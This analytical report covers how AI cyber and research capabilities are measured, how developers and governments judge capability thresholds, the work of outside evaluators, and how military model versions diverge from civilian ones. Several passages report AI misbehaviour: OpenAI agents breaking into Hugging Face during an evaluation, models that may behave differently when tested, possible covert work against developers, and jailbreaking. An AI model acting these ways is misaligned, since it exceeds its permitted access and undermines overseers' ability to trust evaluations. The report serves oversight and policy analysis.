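The real results fit the simple formula loosely. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Under the formula, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about a fifth of the time, and one that averages 22 should finish nearly half the time. Both models finished less often than that, though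 ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck. The shortfall could also arise if some of the later steps were harder than the rest. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists credential theft and reverse engineering among the tasks in the attack, and there is no reason to expect these to be equally difficult.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and notes that large gains do not always require a new release. A rival that tracked only the names of released models would have missed the improvement in Mythos.

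### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has the best-known series of measurements over time. It gives models software tasks, rates each task by how long a skilled person takes, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to that time. The *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the series in round numbers.

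| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The value in the last row is 180 times the value in the first. That is seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one every four to five months. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days using the set of tasks it enlarged in January, compared with 165 days using the old set.

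The series looks smooth on a logarithmic chart, but the individual points are uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks available. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the series with realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

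A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Steady progress in the underlying ability would look like a spurt as models passed through the easier range.

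AISI makes a similar measurement for cyber tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. It uses a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. Experts' recorded times were available for just over a third of the tasks, and the rest rely on estimates. AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not say whether they had started a faster one. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task.

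Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a rise of about five points has gone with a doubling of METR's 80 per cent time horizon. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal research and found that its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. An informal replotting of the data in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. At five points per doubling, 15 points a year would double the time horizon every four months, close to what METR measured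 directly, and 29 points a year would double it every two months.

Whether Anthropic's progress looks like a step or a steeper slope depends on whether unreleased models are included. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with the pace otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models rule out this explanation, though dprkay finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits well. Outsiders cannot examine the question much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

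Naam objects that all these series measure tidy tasks and greatly overstate what models can do in real work. By his calculation, AI agents inside OpenAI reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and those at Google on tasks of about nine. On METR's tasks, the equivalent figure for Mythos was four hours. The gap is partly due to definition, because METR times generally skilled programmers and a specialist may be much faster. But METR's update of November 2026 partly supports him. It added longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in its full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

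### A jump in December 2026

The networks in AISI's spring tests had no active defences, so the institute built a harder network. Zero Energy simulates a company with valuable research, separate administrative domains and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not plant an attack route in it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken control of the research domain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

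A rough calculation suggests that this was faster than the usual pace. If a run can fail through many small, independent errors, the chance of finishing is about e^(−F), where F is the average number of fatal errors per run. Eleven successes in eleven runs make it likely that the true success rate is above 76 per cent, which puts F below 0.27. If the true rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was under 10 per cent, its F was above 2.3, so errors fell at least eightfold. At the usual pace of one halving every four months, that would take a year. The actual gap appears to have been shorter, because AISI was still describing the earlier GPT-5.5 as a new model in May 2026.

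Either progress had sped up, or the newer models had acquired a skill needed to get through the network. There is some evidence for a new skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

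A configuration error also made the test easier than AISI had intended by letting the models reach internal services from the start, although they had no login credentials. No human defenders were watching, AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. These conditions limit what the result implies about real companies, but they don't explain the difference between the models if GPT-5.6 Sol also faced them.

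### Can anyone forecast a transition?

When a model crosses a capability threshold usually depends on how the threshold is defined. Models seem to learn small skills in sudden steps, but nobody has shown that these steps coincide with anything a government would want to be warned about. A threshold such as "can attack a company network unaided" could have been crossed in any of three months in 2026, depending on the criterion. If one success on a weakly defended network is enough, AISI saw that in April. If the model must succeed in more than half of its attempts, the date is May, and if the network must be hardened, it is December. AISI has not yet run the test against human defenders.

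Once the wording is fixed, partial scores can give some warning. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 16 steps, which showed substantial progress. Trends also help, but their errors add up quickly. Suppose a threshold is three doublings away. Models would reach it in 24 months at the doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, but in 14 months at the one it estimated three months later. A 2.3-fold error in the starting horizon, the size ErnestScribbler considers, would move the date by about another five months.

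Experts who know the data well have been surprised too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recounts predicting in mid-January that METR's 50 per cent horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too low. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which a model "solved the first time we used it", as The Jakarta Post quotes the institute in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

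It is easier to forecast when other developers will follow. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI, says models with published weights trail the frontier by four to six months, and it expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A government that learns of a transition only after the leading developer has made it may still have a few months before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

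## How do developers and governments decide that a capability threshold has been crossed?

Governments usually learn that a model has crossed a capability threshold from its developer. In most cases the developer also set the threshold, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. The law has so far left this arrangement in place. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per breach, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that it is unclear what would count as a breach. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also write and supply their own framework.

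### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical one.

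| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production of a threat through connected equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
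| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or for several months produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 |

A hardened system is one whose makers have added extra defences.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. It also has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. All of these thresholds describe what a model can do or help somebody do, so a developer can find that a model has crossed one without learning anything about a use transition.

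The wording leaves a lot to judgement. An IAEA inspector can compare a quantity of uranium with 25 kg, but nobody has a comparable measure for "meaningful" help or "many" hardened systems. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and most kept discretion over important steps such as pausing development. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may behave better than its document requires, and nuclear power is a demanding standard for such a young industry. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the demanding standard does not fully explain the low scores.

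### How a company reaches a finding

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have crossed a capability threshold, and calls that score the *indicative threshold*. These tests measure proxies because nobody can safely test whether a model would help cause a catastrophe.

A model may score badly because it is weak or because of poor *elicitation*, the testers' effort to get its best performance. OpenAI aims to match what a capable attacker could do, so it tests with the most powerful settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, and the best available *scaffolds*, which are software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, its testers should also try fine-tuning the model, since attackers will be able to.

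Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. A success shows that the model can do the task, but after a failure, a user with better tools or more inference compute might still get it to succeed. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is therefore much easier than showing that it hasn't, and a careful company will often have to say that it doesn't know whether its model has crossed one.

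When the automated tests are not enough, OpenAI can commission what it calls deep dives: attempts by human experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and may find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. The finding "reflects holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Other companies' policies have much in common with OpenAI's, including full elicitation and conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

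### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months. Its models' scores had already been rising on capture-the-flag exercises, in which an attacker breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a set of these exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 and applied the safeguards without claiming to have shown that the model needed them.

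The meaning of High was not entirely settled either. *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the OpenAI post that announced the new planning rule, counts a model as High if it can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems. (A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.) The post's standard is more demanding than the framework's own wording for High and quite close to its wording for Critical. The main difference is that a Critical model must succeed against many critical systems, with flaws of every severity, and without human help.

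On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases the conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, but gives no scores. The "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe, which is sensible when tests give only a lower bound on capability. OpenAI acted on it by pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

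It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's response was due to the threshold, because the company was also responding to a second event. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both events as reasons for slowing down. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It also began to monitor all of Astra's work with tools. If the monitoring system reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

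On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out much more evidence than the August statement:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI did not rely on this result.
- OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra gained control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, and used far less text to do it. Along the way it found and used two zero-days.
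- In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra could do things that previously required rare expertise. OpenAI still had to use judgement to rate Astra Critical, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the published expert tests concern one browser and one operating system. That judgement is reasonable, since a flaw in either would expose a great many organisations. But a company that wanted to avoid the label could have responded to the same results by asking for more tests. OpenAI did not publish how many systems the experts tried or how often Astra failed.

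One advantage of exploits as evidence is that outsiders can check them. A software maker can run an exploit that a developer sends it. In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted customers, as Critical, and reported that its researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified the flaws as highly severe and began releasing fixes, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The UK AI Security Institute's December tests of Astra on a hardened simulated network provide similar evidence.

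The finding may not have had the consequences OpenAI had planned. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI paused some work, continued smaller training runs under stricter controls, and restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. It considered its new safeguards sufficient, but outsiders had no way to judge this because on 18 August OpenAI was still promising a revised framework.

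The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, remain more cautious than the competitor, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. So even if everyone agrees that a model is Critical, OpenAI's response may depend on what other companies have done.

### A threshold close to the measured value

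One close case involves Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research, which appears to depend on whether AI has doubled the speed of the company's research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

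In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had access to the private version of the report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who read her METR colleagues' findings, was firmer, saying it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi).

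The disagreement is numerically small. A factor of two is well inside the range METR gave for the speed-up in benchmark progress, and benchmark progress is not quite the same as research speed. Neither Anthropic nor METR could have settled the matter with more careful calculations, and the public version of the report made this less clear than the private one did.

Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from repeating the exercise. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced his statement, in which he also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. His argument has some merit, because evidence that AI is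 accelerating research is probably also evidence about how to accelerate it. Governments would face the same problem if they had to prove such acceleration to each other.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

Scoring choices can matter more than differences between models. In June 2026 METR gave three values for the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the scoring: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, equivalent to about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. Two governments that had agreed to report any model with a horizon above 40 hours could have honestly disagreed about whether this one qualified if they had scored it differently.

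Expert trials measure something close to the real concern, but they are slow and small. OpenAI's biological tests check whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. They don't show whether a novice could then do the work in a laboratory. In the one randomised trial of that question so far, researchers gave the task to 153 novices and found that AI models from mid-2025 provided no significant uplift.

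There may still have been uplift. Suppose the researchers divided the novices evenly, with about 76 in each group, and that 10 per cent of those without AI would succeed at some task. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, AI would have to raise the success rate to about 27 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI doubled the rate to 20 per cent, the trial would miss this about six times in ten, yet a doubling might well count as "meaningful" help under OpenAI's definition. The trial neither supports nor refutes OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to rate ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Models have also improved a great deal since, so a government that waits for a larger trial will get results for models that have been superseded.

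Developers also increasingly use AI to do the measuring. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", as rated by Anthropic's own models. The index rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. It can rise without any change in the work if the rating model overstates Claude's role, or if Anthropic replaces that model with a newer one that applies a broader definition of "leads". The low February figure is somewhat reassuring, because a model that overstated Claude's role should have produced a higher one, but only if Anthropic used the same rating model in both months.

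At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers set shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. It wants to base them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported. Perplexity is another way to express training loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

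A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it changes smoothly and does not run out of hard questions. But it is difficult to compare across companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. This is partly because companies split text into tokens differently. If one model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another divides it into 1,250 tokens with an average loss of 1.6, both have a total loss of 2,000 and predict the passage equally well, but their perplexities are 7.4 and 5.0. An agreement could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text for every model.

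Pachocki also concedes a more serious objection, that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. These gains may account for much of the recent progress in cyber ability. A limit on perplexity would therefore be closer to a limit on pretraining than to a capability threshold. OpenAI's proposal combines perplexity with other tests, and the company wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

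A model may also behave differently in tests than in normal use, which adds some doubt to every result in this section.

### What outsiders can check

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can test models without relying on a company's own results. Both depend largely on developers for access to unreleased models. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it promised to work with government agencies to test the model, but the company decided when to invite them.

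In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The two companies have since carried out these promises in different ways.

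Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It held that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited matters such as customer data and some details of model architecture. On paper, this gives METR more freedom than it had in its earlier, separate review of Anthropic's research. Only a disputed finding will show whether "details of model architecture" covers the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from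 that review.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though the companies give it free use of their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported. It depends on the companies for access, so one that disliked its conclusions could decline to invite it back.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. Transluce has six weeks to judge OpenAI's tests of *alignment*, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and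 Goodfire will analyse what goes on inside models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff it meets. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote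 that METR's assignment was less extensive than METR had proposed.

The assessors did obtain some useful rights. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The right to report a refusal is useful in any inspection regime because readers can then take the refusal into account. The IAEA similarly reports when a state has denied it access. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the terms fell short of the September pledge.

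OpenAI has asked its four assessors to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of them is assigned to check whether a model has crossed OpenAI's High or Critical capability threshold. METR's review of Anthropic's research threshold remains the clearest case of an outsider re-examining a company's threshold decision with access to private data.

Time and the volume of material also limit what outside reviewers can check. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". International inspectors would have at least as much to read and would get less help from their hosts.

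### Unreleased and military models

Some of this scrutiny extends to unreleased models. OpenAI's framework covers AI agents that only its own staff use, if they represent a substantial advance. METR's review of Anthropic included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

OpenAI now also requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During research, models train without live internet access. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI can change these internal rules, but they should leave dated records, and an inspector with the right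 to read them could learn when a model went into internal use.

Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties in checking another country's evaluations: making sure that the tested model is the real one, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and finding tests that measure the right thing. They consider systems that a state develops secretly for internal use harder to monitor. A developer could also use weak elicitation to keep a model's score below an agreed threshold without falsifying it, for example by giving the model poor tools and too little inference compute. To prevent this, inspectors would have to do the elicitation themselves, which requires much more access than watching somebody else's test.

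Military models mostly fall outside the company frameworks, which are designed to prevent misuse and accidents. Under OpenAI's framework, trust in the people who receive a model can count as a safeguard, so a company could presumably give a Critical model to its own country's cyber command without breaking its rules. OpenAI also leaves nuclear weapons out of the areas it tracks most closely, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It intends to consult the American government on that risk.

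The announced terms for embedded evaluators do not mention versions of models adapted for armed forces or intelligence agencies. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model it has found to be below its High capability threshold, it ordinarily adds no safety measures unless it has reason to expect a significant gain in ability. If an army does the fine-tuning on classified data, the army may be the only party that knows what the resulting model can do.

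## At what point does military AI development separate from civilian development?

In 2026 Anthropic sued the American government for barring it from defence work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out undisputed facts about Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, and *Claude Gov*, the versions it makes for national security agencies. These details, which few governments would have volunteered, make it possible to trace how a civilian model becomes a military one and where the development of the two separates.

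### One family of models, two paths

A developer can buy chips and pretrain a model without committing to civilian or military customers. Hickey rates algorithms very low for distinguishability, training data low, and computing power low to medium. He rates computing power slightly higher because battlefield equipment needs durability and security more than speed, so he expects armed forces to run even general-purpose models on older types of chip. That would help an observer only with models that armed forces use in the field or build into weapons. An intelligence agency that uses Claude Gov through a cloud provider can use the same chips as a bank.

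The first differences are small and appear in post-training. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the custom models refuse less often when handling classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, know more of the languages that matter to security agencies, and interpret cybersecurity data better. News agencies could also use the language improvements, and banks could use the cybersecurity ones. Only the changes that concern classified and defence documents point clearly to a military customer.

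A general drop in refusals does not show that military development has separated from civilian development. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the arrangement to suit the agency's work. A scientist who studies dangerous diseases and an officer who plans for biological attacks may both need a model that will discuss pathogens, so an inspector who found that a developer had relaxed refusals would still need to find out which users the change was for.

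Commercial Claude also has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Customers also agree to a usage policy. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic cannot technically enforce these limits or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

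Military development separates most clearly from civilian development when a model moves onto a classified network, because even the developer can then no longer see how it is used. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down the model after delivery. Staff who work inside an agency, like the engineers Anthropic reportedly placed at the NSA, may learn more, but they would have little freedom to disclose it. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, but the public learned of it only in June, when Anthropic announced it and Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that the models could run in top secret environments.

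Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, cloud providers and the Pentagon check its security and test its responses to prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests. Armed forces have good reason to test models thoroughly. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes an experiment in which researchers gave five off-the-shelf models the role of national decision-maker in simulated crises, and all five tended to escalate. But the military's tests take place on computers, and from outside they look much like a bank's tests of a new chatbot.

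The last step links the model to sensors and weapons. The Pentagon's strategy for joint command divides the work into "sense, make sense, and act". AI belongs in the second function, where it organises incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. Claude came into military use of this general kind through the software company Palantir, which, as Anthropic described in 2025, integrated it into customers' workflows on classified networks. Several other AI companies have partnered with defence contractors: OpenAI with Anduril, Meta with Lockheed Martin, and Microsoft with Palantir. Contractors are building systems that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose *kill chains*, the sequences of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A partnership announcement shows that an AI company has military customers, but usually not which model will go into which weapon.

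A single deployment can also serve both military and civilian purposes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, planned to offer Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff. They work on nuclear deterrence as well as energy security and materials science.

### How easy each step is to recognise

The table applies Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes of distinguishability to these steps. The ratings are rough judgements, and the last column assumes a foreign observer who gets no help from the developer.

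| Step | Physical form | Development path | Deployment pattern | Conversion speed | Can an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring chips | Same, except for rugged field equipment | Same suppliers | Same, unless the site is military | Slow: the model still needs weeks or months of training | Rarely |
| Pretraining | Same | Same methods, largely the same data | None yet | Medium: post-training may take about two weeks | No |
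| General post-training | Same | Same methods, and many of the same tasks | Internal use and testing | Fast: new instructions and permissions may be enough | No |
| Military fine-tuning, relaxed refusals | Same | Ordinary methods, special data | Selected customers | Fast and cheap | Only with access to the data |
| Classified network | Ordinary computers in closed facilities | Security vetting and military tests | Cleared users only | Slow the first time, faster afterwards | Sometimes, from contracts and announcements |
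| Links to sensors and weapons | Distinct hardware | Engineering and field trials | Bases, test ranges and military units | Slow | Often for the weapon, rarely for the model inside it |

Specialized training data is probably the best early sign that a model is intended for military use. Hickey points out that a fine-tuning data set is better evidence of its owner's intentions than pretraining data, because it is smaller and more specific. A developer who trains a model on satellite and sensor data to spot missiles on the move, for example, probably has a military purpose. Rules can also depend on the type of data. A 2023 American executive order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for general-purpose models. But an army would usually classify its own data, so the best evidence of a model's military purpose would usually be hidden.

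How quickly civilian AI can be converted to military use depends on what else that use requires. The Ploughshares Monitor reports that a drug-discovery model generated 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. Making and using one would still have required a laboratory, chemicals and a way to deliver it, while a cyber attack requires few such extra steps.

Anthropic was cleared to support top secret projects after an 18-month vetting process, which probably took longer than any of the training steps. The process could have given a foreign intelligence service ample warning, but a company goes through it only once. After that, each new model needs only the Pentagon's tests, so the warning for the next transition is much shorter.

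### Different permissions on the same model

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that limited its answers in areas such as cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was meant for selected organisations in Project Glasswing, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained*. Glasswing then had about 200 members, including the US government. Anthropic pairs the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in the same way, and OpenAI also reserves Astra's strongest cyber features for selected users.

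Fable and Mythos have the same parameters, training compute and pretraining data. They differ in which requests they will answer and who may send them. Anthropic can change these restrictions for a customer without training a new model. A user can sometimes get around them by *jailbreaking* the model, which means tricking it into bypassing its safeguards.

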